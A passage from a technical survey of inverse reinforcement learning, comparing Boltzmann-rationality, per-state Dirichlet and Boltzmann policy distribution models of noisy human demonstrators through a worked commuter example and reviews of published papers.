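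Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this version computationally very inefficient with long demonstrations. Almost every guess drawn from the prior explains long demonstrations badly, and because a guess's weight is a product over the tasks, a bad fit on one task is enough to make the weight negligible. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also call the softmax form awkward and hard to justify, and propose a prior on how close the policy is to optimal as a more natural alternative.

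### Noise that differs by place, person or level

With a single β, the observer assumes that the person is equally careful everywhere. He can instead give each state its own β, drawn from a common prior. A walker could then be reliable at the church, where she is paying attention, and erratic at the bank, where she is usually on the phone. But unless the observer also learns the common prior from the data, he can no longer use a mistake at the bank to judge how careful she is at the church, so he needs to see several choices at each corner. The ceiling of one half on the probability of a mistake also remains in every state, because each β still makes the better action more likely.

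Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person two parameters. One is a β that measures how consistently the person picks what seems best to her. The other is a reward bias ε, the difference between the reward she acts on and the true one. Person i follows the policy

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ × Q_soft(s, a)), with Q_soft computed for the reward r + εᵢ.

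The bias allows the probability of choosing the worse option to exceed one half. A commuter who wrongly believes that A is quicker can take it every day with high β, although B is better. However, an observer who watches only her cannot tell whether she is mistaken or A really is better for her. The method therefore needs several demonstrators and a penalty that keeps the biases small, so that whatever the demonstrators have in common counts as the true reward. Any misconception they all share will end up in the inferred reward.

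Beliaev and Pedarsani look for the single combination of r, βᵢ and εᵢ that makes the demonstrations most probable, without putting a prior on β. They adjust the shared reward to match all the demonstrators, weighted by their βs, so careful people count for more. They raise a person's β when she earns more than the current model predicts, measured by her own version of the reward, and lower it when she earns less. Several rewards can fit equally well, so the method is not guaranteed to find the true one.

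The method was tested in gridworlds with 121 combinations of noise and bias. The recovered policies did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the gains were clearest when demonstrators were precise but biased. As in 2011, the simulated demonstrators followed the model that the method assumes.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also mixed recordings of skilled human players with simulated play in two Atari games, and their method scored 17 per cent higher than one that treats all demonstrations alike. This is weak evidence about human error, because the human recordings also differed from the simulated ones in colour and frame rate, and the improvement may come from separating the two kinds of recording.

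A person can also plan well and move clumsily. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, model these separately for a robot that learns a household task from one to three demonstrations. One of their tasks is to put utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The robot considers possible intentions, written as short programs, and asks how likely each would make the demonstration. That likelihood has two factors:

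P(movement | intention) = Σ over plans of P(movement | plan) × P(plan | intention).

A plan here is a sequence such as "pick up the spatula, place it in the pot, pick up the brush". The movement has a separate Boltzmann model with its own β, in which the probability of a motion falls exponentially with its cost. A wobbly arm then needn't suggest a strange goal, while putting the brush in before the spatula can still count as evidence about the intended order. With a single β for planning and movement, an observer who allows for a shaky hand must also allow for poor planning.

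Zandonati and colleagues report success rates 34 percentage points higher than those of comparison systems after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The comparison systems did not score intentions with a planner at all, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from modelling the two kinds of error separately.

### What a wrong noise level costs

Many methods still fix β in advance, and setting it too high is more harmful than setting it too low. Suppose that B is better and the commuter's true scaled gap is 0.5. She will take A on at least three of four mornings about 15 per cent of the time. When she does, an observer who assumes a gap of 4 will give odds of at least 2,981 to one in favour of the wrong route, while one who assumes 0.5 will give odds of at most 7.4 to one. Now suppose that her true gap is 4. She will take B on all four mornings 93 per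 cent of the time, and the observer who assumes 0.5 will then recommend the right route, though at odds of only 7.4 to one, which is less confident than he should be.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues made this argument more generally in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). If a person makes a choice that loses some reward, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most exp(−β × loss). The higher the assumed β, the more heavily a single mistake counts against her true reward. As β grows, the posterior also concentrates on the rewards under which the choice was optimal, so the observer becomes more confident whether or not he is right.

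They add that if the person is optimal, underestimating β does no harm, because her true reward still maximises the likelihood at any β. This is not true in general, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, which also depends on the reward. If one candidate reward makes A slightly better than the alternative and another makes it much better, choosing A always favours the second candidate, even if the first is true. The claim holds when the candidates assign the same values to the options in a different order, as with the two routes.

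Ghosal and colleagues then compared a default β of 1 with a β fitted to each person. To fit it, they told the person which reward to pursue, watched her choices, and found the β that made those choices most probable. In simulated gridworlds, the fitted β gave much better results than the default when people were very noisy, and its results were close to those from using the true β.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors were systematic, such as those who gave too little weight to the future. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another, and when this bias was extreme, no softmax policy for any reward matched their behaviour well. For extremely short-sighted people, the softmax model matched the behaviour closely, but almost equally well for every candidate reward, so the observer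 could not tell which was true.

Their study of real people had only seven participants, who each steered through a gridworld with slippery controls and chose between pairs of paths. Fitting β improved the inferences from steering, which was difficult, but made no difference to those from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The same person can therefore need a different β for each kind of evidence. The value of β also affects which kind of evidence the observer should ask for next. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were accurate, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, because a demonstration gives a noisy person many more ways to do something uninformative.

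In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar test of their own method. They tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, ranging from nearly random to optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. They compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator each gave to the truly best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more demonstrations, matching the true value mattered more, but slightly underestimating β was still safer than overestimating it.

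The demonstrators were again simulated, and the test measured the accuracy of the predicted actions, not of the inferred reward. It supports a cautious choice of β when the observer has to fix a value, but it does not show how noisy people are. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the same β that had generated the demonstrations. They left inferring both β and the reward to future work, although Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had done so for small problems in 2011.

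## Independent Dirichlet distributions at each state

The softmax form caps the probability of a mistake at one half. An observer can remove this cap by allowing any action probabilities at each state, but then needs a distribution over those probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution.

### The distribution and the product over states

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, which are lists of k nonnegative numbers q₁, …, q_k that add up to one. Its symmetric form has the density

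p(q₁, …, q_k) = [Γ(kα) / Γ(α)^k] × q₁^(α−1) × … × q_k^(α−1),

where α is a positive number called the concentration. The gamma functions in front only make the total probability equal to one. If α is 1, the exponents are zero and every vector is equally likely. If α is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the density is highest where some of the probabilities are close to zero. If α is above 1, the density is highest near an even mixture of all the actions.

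With two routes, this becomes a distribution for q, the commuter's probability of taking route A. About 58 per cent of commuters take the same route at least 95 per cent of the time when α = 0.2, compared with 10 per cent when α = 1.

To get a prior over whole policies, the observer draws one vector for each state, independently of the others:

P(π) = ∏ₛ Dir(π(·|s); α, …, α).

The person then keeps the same vectors throughout. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, call this the static model and use it to recover policies from behaviour without inferring the goals behind them. Laidlaw and Dragan use the same product as the base measure of the Boltzmann policy distribution.

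### Updating by counting

Suppose a person has visited a state n times and taken action i on nᵢ of those visits. For a given vector, the probability of this record is q₁^n₁ × … × q_k^n_k. Multiplying it by the prior density adds nᵢ to the exponent of qᵢ. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with α + nᵢ in place of α for action i. The average of qᵢ under a Dirichlet distribution is its own parameter divided by the sum of all k parameters, so

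P(next action is i) = (nᵢ + α) / (n + kα).

In effect, the observer starts as if he had already seen the person take each action α times.

The formula also gives the chance that a person takes the same action on her first two visits to a state. After one visit, the action she took has a count of 1, so she repeats it with probability (1 + α)/(1 + kα). With six actions, this is 0.55 for α = 0.2 and 0.29 for α = 1. It approaches one sixth as α grows, and 1 as α approaches zero. A small α therefore expresses a belief that people are consistent, without any belief about which action they favour.

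For the commuter, k is 2, and the forecasts of route A develop as follows.

| Mornings seen, all on route A | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

If B is known to be the better route, the Boltzmann models with a scaled gap of 4 still give A a probability of 0.018 on day five, and the prior with two possible noise levels gives it 0.38. The Dirichlet forecasts are far more plausible for someone who has taken A four days running. But the Dirichlet forecast for the first morning is 0.50 even when the observer knows that B is better, because the formula cannot take that knowledge into account.

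The probability of a record under this prior depends only on how often the person took each action in each state. Statisticians call such choices *exchangeable* because swapping two of them leaves the probability unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a fixed vector of probabilities and then made every choice independently from it. A repeated choice therefore counts as evidence of a stable habit. Each morning on A shifts belief towards vectors that favour A, which raises the predicted probability of A the next morning.

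Exchangeability also means that the observer ignores order. If a person alternates between the routes for 100 days, the observer still gives each route a probability of one half for the next day. If she takes A for 200 days and then B for 20, he gives A a 91 per cent chance on the following day (with α = 0.2), although she has probably changed her habit.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) tested whether a neural network could learn the counting rule from examples. The network was trained on simulated agents moving around random 11 × 11 grids. Each agent had a single vector of five action probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and used it at every position. When all the agents' vectors were drawn using the same α, the network learned to approximate the exact Bayesian forecast for a new agent, without having the rule built in. The experiment shows that a general-purpose predictor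 can learn this prior from a population that fits it, but provides no evidence that human behaviour fits it.

An observer who doesn't know α can put a prior on it, as Šošić and colleagues suggest, and then learn how consistent a person is. Suppose that α is the same at every corner and is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. After she takes route A on four mornings, the probability that α is 0.2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. The probability that she makes the same choice on her first two visits to another corner with two options rises from 0.76 to 0.79. The observer has learned that she tends to repeat herself, but still has no idea which way she will turn at that corner.

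### Why the counts say nothing about goals

The observer has improved his answer to the question about day five but can no longer answer the one about which route is better. The reward enters the marginal likelihood P(D | r) only through P(π | r), the weight given to each policy. The prior P(π) above doesn't mention the reward, so these weights, and therefore P(D | r), are the same for every r. If m is this common value of P(D | r), Bayes' rule gives

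P(r | D) = P(r) × m / Σ_r′ [P(r′) × m] = P(r).

The posterior over rewards equals the prior. With α = 0.2, four mornings on A have a probability of 0.37 whether A or B is the better route, so the odds stay at one to one. No amount of data would change this, so after ten years the observer would know the commuter's policy almost exactly but would have learned nothing about what she wants.

The proof uses only the fact that the prior over policies does not depend on the reward, so it also applies to priors that are not Dirichlet. A Dirichlet prior can carry information about goals if its parameters depend on the reward. Suppose the parameters still add up to 0.4, as they do with α = 0.2, but the observer divides them between the routes in the softmax proportions for a scaled gap of 4. The better route then gets 0.393 and the worse one 0.007. Seeing her take A on the first morning multiplies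 the odds that A is better by 54.6, just as in the Boltzmann models. The next three mornings on A together less than double the odds, which end at about 100 to one instead of 8.9 million to one. If the observer knows that B is better, the probability he gives to her taking A starts at 0.018 and reaches 0.91 on day five. Most of the evidence about her goal comes from the first choice, because the later ones could be habit.

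This construction still treats mistakes at different states as independent. Two alternatives work with whole policies. The Boltzmann policy distribution multiplies each policy's Dirichlet density by the exponential of the policy's return. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first infer the policy, then decide which rewards it might serve by using a prior on how close to optimal it is.

### Imitation with smoothing

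Without such a repair, the observer estimates a policy from frequencies and pulls the estimates slightly towards an even mixture. At α = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule, which adds one to every count. The estimated policy can be used to imitate the person, or as input to another method of finding the reward.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used it in the second way when they ran older methods for comparison. One of these, a linear program by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, finds a reward that makes the best action in each state better than the second best by as much as possible. It needs the demonstrator's policy at every state as input. In the mazes, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis supplied the smoothed estimate because it was more stable than the raw frequencies, which are zero divided by zero at any square the demonstrator never entered. The counts are used only to estimate the policy, so any conclusion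 about the reward comes from the linear program's assumption that the policy is optimal.

An imitator has no basis for prediction when circumstances change. If the city opens a third route to the office, the counts contain no information about it, but an observer who knows what the commuter wants can guess whether she will use it.

Šošić and colleagues nevertheless give good reasons for leaving goals out. To detect a fault or a fraud, for example, one may want to know whether a system has departed from its normal behaviour, and the new behaviour may be so far from optimal that no simple reward function explains it. They also point out that knowing a person's intention helps predict her behaviour in new situations, but an observer who gets the intention wrong will get those predictions wrong.

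Their method also works when the observer can't see the actions and has, for example, only the positions recorded by a walker's phone. He starts with a guess at the policy and repeats two steps. First, he samples an action for each movement, choosing action a with probability proportional to π(a|s) times the probability that a leads from s to the next recorded state. Second, he counts the sampled actions at each state and draws new action probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distributions. Over many rounds, the sampled policies approximate the posterior. The transition probabilities cancel when the observer can see the actions, but here he needs them to interpret each movement. He must know them fairly well in advance, or he could explain any movement by changing the transitions instead of the policy.

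### What counts as the same state

What the observer learns about habits depends on how he defines the states. Suppose the state includes the day of the week, and the commuter takes route A from Monday to Thursday. The observer has never seen her in the Friday state, so he gives route A a probability of 0.50 on Friday. If the state left out the weekday, the probability would be 0.95. If the state included both the weekday and the time to the second, no state would ever recur and he would never learn anything about her habits.

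Defining states too coarsely also causes problems. A woman who cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet days is perfectly predictable, but an observer who leaves the weather out of the state will think she chooses at random. Near-duplicates in the list of actions also distort the initial forecast, as they do under the exponential rule.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people take the same action in the same state and similar actions in similar states. The product of Dirichlet distributions captures only the first of these tendencies. Under this prior, someone who has gone round the right side of an obstacle twenty times is no more likely to go right when she starts one step further back.

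The marginal likelihood can help to choose how to divide the mornings into states. With α = 0.2, four mornings on A have probability 0.37 if they share a state and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if each weekday has its own state. An observer with no initial preference between these two descriptions would favour the shared state by about 6 to 1. Suppose instead that the cyclist rides on two dry days and takes the bus on two wet ones. This record has probability 0.013 with a single state and 0.184 with separate states for dry and wet days, so the data favour the division by weather by about 15 to 1.

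Šošić and colleagues use this comparison to learn the division along with the policy. States in the same group share one vector of action probabilities, and the number of groups is not fixed beforehand. Their prior on groupings is a *distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process*, in which each state links to itself or to another state, usually a nearby one, and states connected by links form a group. The person's action at one corner can then help predict her action at the next. The groups show which differences between situations affect her choices, but not why.

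Another solution is to borrow counts from similar states. In *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies* (2024), an agent already has a policy learned by imitation, but the policy may handle some situations badly. In such a situation, the agent retrieves k similar moments from an expert's demonstrations and counts the expert's actions in them. The parameters of the Dirichlet prior are the policy's action probabilities multiplied by k, which gives the policy and the demonstrations equal weight. If the policy gives an action probability 0.2 and the expert took it in 8 of 10 retrieved moments, the action's posterior mean probability is (2 + 8)/20, or one half. The quality of this estimate depends on how well the method measures similarity.

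*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) replaces the table of separate states with rules. A policy consists of small programs that detect features of a situation, and a probabilistic grammar generates each program independently. The policy's prior probability is proportional to the product of the programs' probabilities, so policies with fewer and shorter programs are more likely. A rule such as "turn towards the park if you can see it" then applies even at corners where the observer has never seen the person.

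### Policies with memory and no fixed size

*Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, 2010) proposed a richer prior for people or programs that cannot see the full state of the world. Its policies are *finite-state controllers*, which have a small memory and are always at one of several nodes. The current node determines the probability of each action, and the node and the next observation together determine the probability of each following node. The alternating commuter, whom counting at a single state cannot represent, needs two nodes, one for "take A, then go to the other node" and one for "take B, then go back".

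The observer doesn't know how many nodes a person uses, so the prior allows infinitely many but concentrates on a few. Its upper layer sets the overall popularity of the nodes, like breaking a stick of length one. The first node gets a random share, the second gets a random share of what is left, and so on for ever. If each break takes half of the remainder on average, the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the lower layer, each combination of node and observation has its own probabilities for the next node, drawn from a distribution centred on the upper layer's shares. Because all combinations share the upper layer, a controller keeps returning to the same few nodes. If each combination drew its next nodes from scratch, the controller would never return to one it had used before.

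To infer a controller, the observer alternates between guessing which node the person was at on each step and updating the probabilities given those guesses. The prior is *non-parametric*, meaning that the number of parameters isn't fixed in advance, so the number of nodes in use can grow to fit the data.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues obtained this prior by swapping the inputs and outputs of an existing one. A year earlier, Doshi-Velez's *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* had defined a prior over models of the world, which take an agent's actions as inputs and produce observations. If observations are the inputs and actions are the outputs, the same mathematics describes an agent, and the hidden states of the world become the nodes of a controller.

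In one test, the optimal policy on a grid was to go east to a wall and then south. The squares had irrelevant colours. An agent with a prior only over worlds inferred many hidden states to account for the colours and could not learn any of them well. A version that also favoured worlds with simple optimal policies learned faster, without seeing an expert.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues then compared several methods on ten standard problems with between 2 and 16,321 states. Their best method, which alternated between sampling worlds and sampling policies, earned the highest final reward on nine. It also searched differently from the other methods, so this result does not isolate the effect of the policy prior. Two of the other methods allow a closer comparison, since both sampled worlds first and used expert demonstrations. The one with the policy prior did better on the seven smallest problems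 and worse on the three largest. All the experts were programs, and the score was the learning agent's own reward, so the experiments don't show how well such controllers describe people.

*Compositional Policy Priors* (Wingate, Diuk and colleagues, 2013) applies the counting idea to whole sequences of actions. It generates a policy from a grammar, in which "go grocery shopping" might expand into "go to the mall" and "buy groceries", and "go to the mall" into "take the bus" and "get off at the mall". The program can store a sequence it has generated and reuse it, and each use makes further reuse more likely. Part of the shopping trip can then reappear in a trip to the bank, so a habit carries over between tasks as well as between states.

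The proof about goals still applies to a prior that favours small controllers or short programs but ignores the reward, so the posterior over rewards still equals the prior over rewards. Doshi-Velez and colleagues connect policies to rewards by multiplying each policy's prior weight by exp(V), where V is the policy's value given a world and its rewards. An expert's actions are then evidence about what earns reward.

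They do not rescale these weights separately for each world, so worlds in which simple policies earn a lot also start out more probable. That suits an agent that wants a manageable model and can check the rewards itself. An observer inferring a person's goals has to divide by the total weight for each reward, because otherwise adding one to every reward would make a hypothesis more probable without changing the behaviour it predicts.

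The exponential is also open to question. By 2013, Wingate and Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on both projects, and their colleagues were calling terms of the form exp(V) often ad hoc. They replaced the exponential with the probability that a policy is better than every policy tried so far. That probability makes sense for an agent searching for the best policy, but a commuter who has taken the same slow road for years may never have searched for a faster one.

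## Weighting whole policies by their return

An observer who uses independent Dirichlet priors can learn the commuter's habits but not her goals, while one who uses a Boltzmann model with a fixed β can learn only her goals. Laidlaw and Dragan designed the Boltzmann policy distribution to let an observer learn both. They assume that a person picks a whole policy and then keeps it, and that the probability of picking a policy rises exponentially with its return.

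### The definition and the errors it implies

Given a reward r, the probability density of a policy is

P(π | r) = μ(π) × exp(β J(π)) / Z(r).

J(π) is the return of the policy. The base measure μ(π) weights policies before the observer considers the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan use a product of Dirichlet distributions, one for each state, usually with α = 0.2. The *normalising constant* Z(r) is the total weight of all policies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

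If β is 0, only the base measure matters. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on policies that are close to optimal.

The return is an average over everything that might happen, so the person in this model cannot count on being lucky, as she could in the plain trajectory formula. She can still be careless. Suppose she chooses once between two options and α is 1, so the base measure treats every probability of picking the worse option as equally likely. With a scaled gap of 1, 4 or 8, the chance that she picks the worse option is 0.42, 0.23 or 0.12. The softmax rule gives 0.27, 0.018 and 0.0003 for the same gaps.

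For large gaps, the chance of a mistake is roughly α divided by the scaled gap, so it falls much more slowly than the exponential in the formula might suggest. A policy that makes a terrible mistake one time in a hundred lowers its expected return by only a hundredth of the mistake's full loss. There are many such policies, and the exponential barely penalises them. For the shortcut that ends in disaster half the time, where the scaled gap is 50.5, the distribution gives a 2 per cent chance that she takes it, while maximum causal entropy gives about 1 in 10²². Neither figure comes from data on people, but the difference matters to anyone using the model to predict rare, serious errors.

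### Why past actions now matter

To predict the next action, the observer first updates his belief about the policy. He multiplies the prior density of each policy by the probabilities that it gives to the actions he has seen:

P(π | past) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β J(π)) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}).

He then averages the policies' predictions for the current state, using these updated weights:

P(aₜ = a | past, sₜ) = ∫ π(a|sₜ) P(π | past) dπ.

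In the trajectory model, the only term that depended on the history cancelled. Here, past actions change the relative weights of the policies, so their effect doesn't cancel unless the prior puts all its mass on one policy.

The size of the effect is easy to find when a person visits the same state twice. Let q be the probability that her policy gives to some action there. The observer expects the action on the first visit with probability E[q]. If he sees it, he expects it on the second visit with probability

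E[q²] / E[q] = E[q] + Var(q) / E[q].

The last term is zero for a single fixed policy and positive whenever the observer is unsure of q. For two different states, the covariance between their action probabilities replaces the variance, so observing an action in one state changes the forecast for the other only if those probabilities are correlated under the prior.

Laidlaw and Dragan introduce the idea with a figure of their three-route version of the commuter's problem. Route B has the highest reward, but the person takes A on each of the first four days. In the figure, the density over policies at first favours those that mostly choose B, then shifts after the four walks towards those that choose A. It now predicts A for day five with high probability, while the trajectory model still predicts B. The caption adds that the observer knows the reward and cannot revise it, so the figure covers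 only prediction.

### The two routes again

With two routes and a known base measure, the forecast and the inference about her preference can both be calculated exactly. The numbers that follow are calculations for this simpler case, not results from Laidlaw and Dragan. The return here is that of a single morning's walk.

Let x be the probability that the commuter's policy assigns to route A. If B is better, putting probability x on A lowers her scaled return by 4x, so with α = 1 the density of x is proportional to exp(−4x). If A is better, the density is proportional to exp(4x). The forecasts below assume that the observer knows that B is better, while the odds are for an observer who started out neutral about which route is better.

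| Mornings seen, all on route A | Forecast of A, α = 1 | Odds that A is better, α = 1 | Forecast of A, α = 0.2 | Odds that A is better, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 3.3 | 0.48 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 10 | 0.83 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 13 | 0.89 | 36 |

The observer at first reasonably expects that she will probably take the better route, but drops this expectation when she keeps taking the other one. A softmax observer with a fixed gap keeps the expectation whatever she does, and an observer with an independent Dirichlet prior starts without it.

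The softmax rule gave odds of 8.9 million to one both for four mornings on A and for the mixed record of 104 mornings on A and 100 on B. Weighting whole policies, with α = 1, gives 13 to one for the four mornings and only 1.08 to one for the mixed record. An observer who uses the policy distribution concludes from the mixed record that she has no firm habit, and the lack of a firm habit is about equally likely whichever route is better.

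A smaller α speeds up both kinds of learning. If people are nearly deterministic, the first morning's walk reveals most of the policy, and later walks add little evidence.

### Why endless repetition counts as one choice

The odds that route A is better never exceed e⁴, or about 54.6, however many mornings she takes it. With α = 1, the odds reach 28 after ten mornings and 50 after a hundred.

The proof compares the two densities. When A is better, the density of x is exp(4x)/13.4. When B is better, it is exp(4(1 − x))/13.4. The constant is the same in both because swapping the names of the routes turns one case into the other. The ratio of the densities is therefore exp(8x − 4), which is largest at x = 1, where it equals e⁴. Now take any record D of her choices. A policy gives the record the same probability whichever route is better, so

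P(D | A better) = ∫ P(D | x) p(x | A better) dx ≤ e⁴ × ∫ P(D | x) p(x | B better) dx = e⁴ × P(D | B better).

The argument works for any α and any record. As the record of repeated A grows, the observer becomes sure that x is close to 1, and the odds approach the bound.

Under the softmax rule, a single morning on route A gives odds of exactly e⁴ at this gap, so a lifetime of mornings on A carries the same weight in the policy-weighting model as one Boltzmann choice. This is because the policy-weighting model assumes the commuter made one decision, to adopt the habit, and each further walk only helps the observer identify that decision more precisely.

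An observer who began 99.9 per cent sure that B was better would still favour B by 18 to 1 after watching her take A for the rest of her life. With the softmax rule, he would have come to favour A after two mornings. So even unlimited observation of one person in one situation identifies only her policy, not her reward.

The bound applies to each policy someone adopts, so the observer can learn more by watching additional policies. Two commuters with the same preferences who settled on their routes separately can give odds of up to e⁸, or 2,981 to one. The same holds for one person who moves to another town and has to choose again. Whether the bound is realistic depends on how often people reconsider. Someone who compares the routes again every month provides new evidence each time, but the distribution treats her whole record as one decision.

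The figure of 54.6 also depends on counting only one morning's return. Laidlaw and Dragan define J as the discounted sum of all future rewards. If the commuter's return covers every future morning and each counts 10 per cent less than the one before, the total is ten mornings' worth, and the scaled gap between always taking A and always taking B becomes 40. With α = 1, the forecast of A then starts at 0.025 and reaches only 0.125 after four mornings on A. The odds that A is better reach about 97,000 to one, and the bound rises to e⁴⁰. A person who weighed a habit by its lifetime harm would hardly ever adopt a bad one. The observer has to set β and the horizon together, because a forecast that adapts quickly at one horizon may barely move at another.

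### Mistakes in different places

In the simplest problems, under the Boltzmann policy distribution, seeing someone make a mistake in one place gives an observer no added reason to expect mistakes elsewhere.

Suppose that each episode is a single decision. The person finds herself in state s with probability d(s), takes one action, receives a reward and stops. Her return is then a sum with one term for each state:

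J(π) = Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a).

The exponential of a sum is a product, and the base measure is also a product over states, so the distribution splits into one independent factor for each state. An observer who knows the reward therefore learns nothing from a mistake in one state about what the person will do in any other. The same is true when she makes many decisions, provided that her actions do not affect which states come next.

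The predictions therefore depend on how finely the observer divides the task into states. Suppose he records the weekday, so that each of five states comes up one morning in five. In each state the scaled gap falls from 4 to 0.8, and with α = 1 the predicted chance of taking the worse route rises from 0.23 to 0.43, although the commuter has not changed. The forecast for Friday stays at 0.43 even after the observer sees her take A from Monday to Thursday. In general, an observer who divides a task into more states has to raise β to predict the same quality of behaviour. This may be part of why Laidlaw and Dragan chose β by testing, using the lowest value that did not make the predicted policies earn almost nothing.

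When actions affect later states, the return contains products of action probabilities from different states, so these probabilities are not independent under the prior. The woman at the church is an example, in the case where one of the two streets at the bank is worse by a scaled gap of 4. If she turns right with probability u, and at the bank picks the bad street with probability v, her scaled return relative to the best path is −4uv. With α = 1, the density of her policy is proportional to exp(−4uv), which does not split into a factor for u and a factor for v.

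Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, she turns right with probability 0.38, compared with one half or slightly more in the action and trajectory models. Unlike those models, it represents someone who avoids places where she makes mistakes, because a policy that is unreliable at the bank has a higher return if it seldom goes there.

The link also helps the observer predict her behaviour at corners where he has never seen her. Before he sees anything, he expects her to take the bad street with probability 0.38 if she reaches the bank. This falls to 0.33 after he sees her turn right once, and to 0.25 after ten right turns, even if he never sees what she does next. It falls because someone who keeps going to the bank probably knows her way from there.

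A policy's choices in different states can also tend to match. Laidlaw and Dragan's simulated agent has to get round an obstacle, and a policy that heads right on one square and back to the left on the next wastes steps. Policies with a high return therefore tend to choose the same direction on neighbouring squares.

All of these links arise because one action affects the value of another. The Dirichlet base measure ignores similarity between states, so if a woman always uses the left-hand door of two identical doors at her office, the observer has no reason under this distribution to expect the same at her gym. To represent such a tendency, the observer would need a base measure that already connects the two places, for example through the groups of states that Šošić and colleagues use.

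### Why rarely visited states have larger errors

The factor d(s) in the return also determines where the model predicts mistakes. Suppose a choice with a scaled gap of 4 comes up in one episode out of ten. The density of the probability x of choosing badly is then proportional to exp(−0.4x), instead of the exp(−4x) that would apply if the choice came up in every episode. With α = 1, this raises the predicted chance of a mistake from 0.23 to 0.47. Under the softmax rule, the chance is 0.018 however often the choice comes up.

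These choices also give almost no evidence of what the person wants. By the same proof as before, observing this choice any number of times can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.5. Higher stakes make up for rarity. A choice that comes up a tenth as often but matters ten times as much has the same effect on the return, so the model predicts the same error rate. Discounting works like rarity, because it reduces the weight of states that the person reaches late. In a problem with several steps, her own policy also affects how often she visits a state. If she never turns right at the church, her choice at the bank has no effect on her return, and all tendencies there are equally likely under the distribution.

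People plausibly make more mistakes in unfamiliar places, but the usual reason is lack of practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models the effect of practice directly. The person follows a softmax policy based on her current estimates of each action's value. The model caps the total error in these estimates over her visits to a state at a limit that grows more slowly than the number of visits. If the limit is the square root of the number of visits, for example, her average error is at most 0.5 over four visits and 0.1 over a hundred.

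The two models make the same prediction about a corner that she has seen only twice, but they differ about one that she passes every tenth morning for years. The learning model predicts small errors there because she has had plenty of practice. The Boltzmann policy distribution still gives the corner only a tenth of the weight, so it predicts large errors, which would fit someone who never thought it worth working out the best way from there.

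An observer who finds neither account convincing can set the error rate for each state separately. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, cites the Boltzmann policy distribution as promising research on systematic errors, but takes what he calls a "measured step" by replacing the constant β with a function β(s). A rarely visited state can then have a high β if the data support it. However, this loses the link between repeated actions, because a given reward and β(s) again determine a single policy.

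### The constant that changes with the reward

When Laidlaw and Dragan predict actions, they can ignore the normalising constant Z(r). They know the reward, so the constant is the same for every policy and cancels. An observer who wants to infer the reward has to compare different values of r, each with its own constant:

P(D | r) = (1 / Z(r)) × ∫ μ(π) exp(β J_r(π)) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T) dπ,

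Z(r) = ∫ μ(π) exp(β J_r(π)) dπ.

J_r is the return under the candidate reward r. The problem did not show up when we compared "A is better" with "B is better", because the constant Z was 13.4 in both cases. It does show up when we add a third possibility, which is that the commuter doesn't care which route she takes, so both routes earn 0. Every policy then has a weight of 1, and Z is also 1. We can compare this with the hypothesis that A earns 4 more than B in scaled reward, again with α = 1.

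The observer sees her take route B four times. If he leaves out the constants, the integral is 0.475 for "A is better" and 0.2 for "she doesn't care". He would then favour "A is better" by more than 2 to 1, although she has never taken A. Dividing 0.475 by its constant, 13.4, gives 0.035, so the correct odds are 5.6 to 1 against "A is better". The error occurs because a hypothesis with higher rewards increases the weight of nearly every policy, including those that make her actual behaviour likely.

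The same difficulty arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which studies a closely related problem. A designer writes a reward function for a robot and tests it in one environment. This reward is a proxy for what she wants, and may leave out something that did not come up in the test. In the paper's example, she tests the robot on grass and dirt, and it later encounters lava. Their method infers her true reward by assuming that she picks a proxy with probability proportional to exp(β × expected true reward), where the expectation is over the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test environment. This applies the Boltzmann policy distribution's exponential rule only to policies that some proxy reward would produce.

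Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the constant as a form of calibration. It measures how well the behaviour produced by all the possible proxies would score under the candidate reward, so raising the reward of everything does not increase a candidate's likelihood. But computing it requires summing or integrating over all the proxies and solving a planning problem for each one. Statisticians call such a likelihood *doubly intractable*, because it contains an intractable constant for each hypothesis in addition to the usual constant in Bayes' rule.

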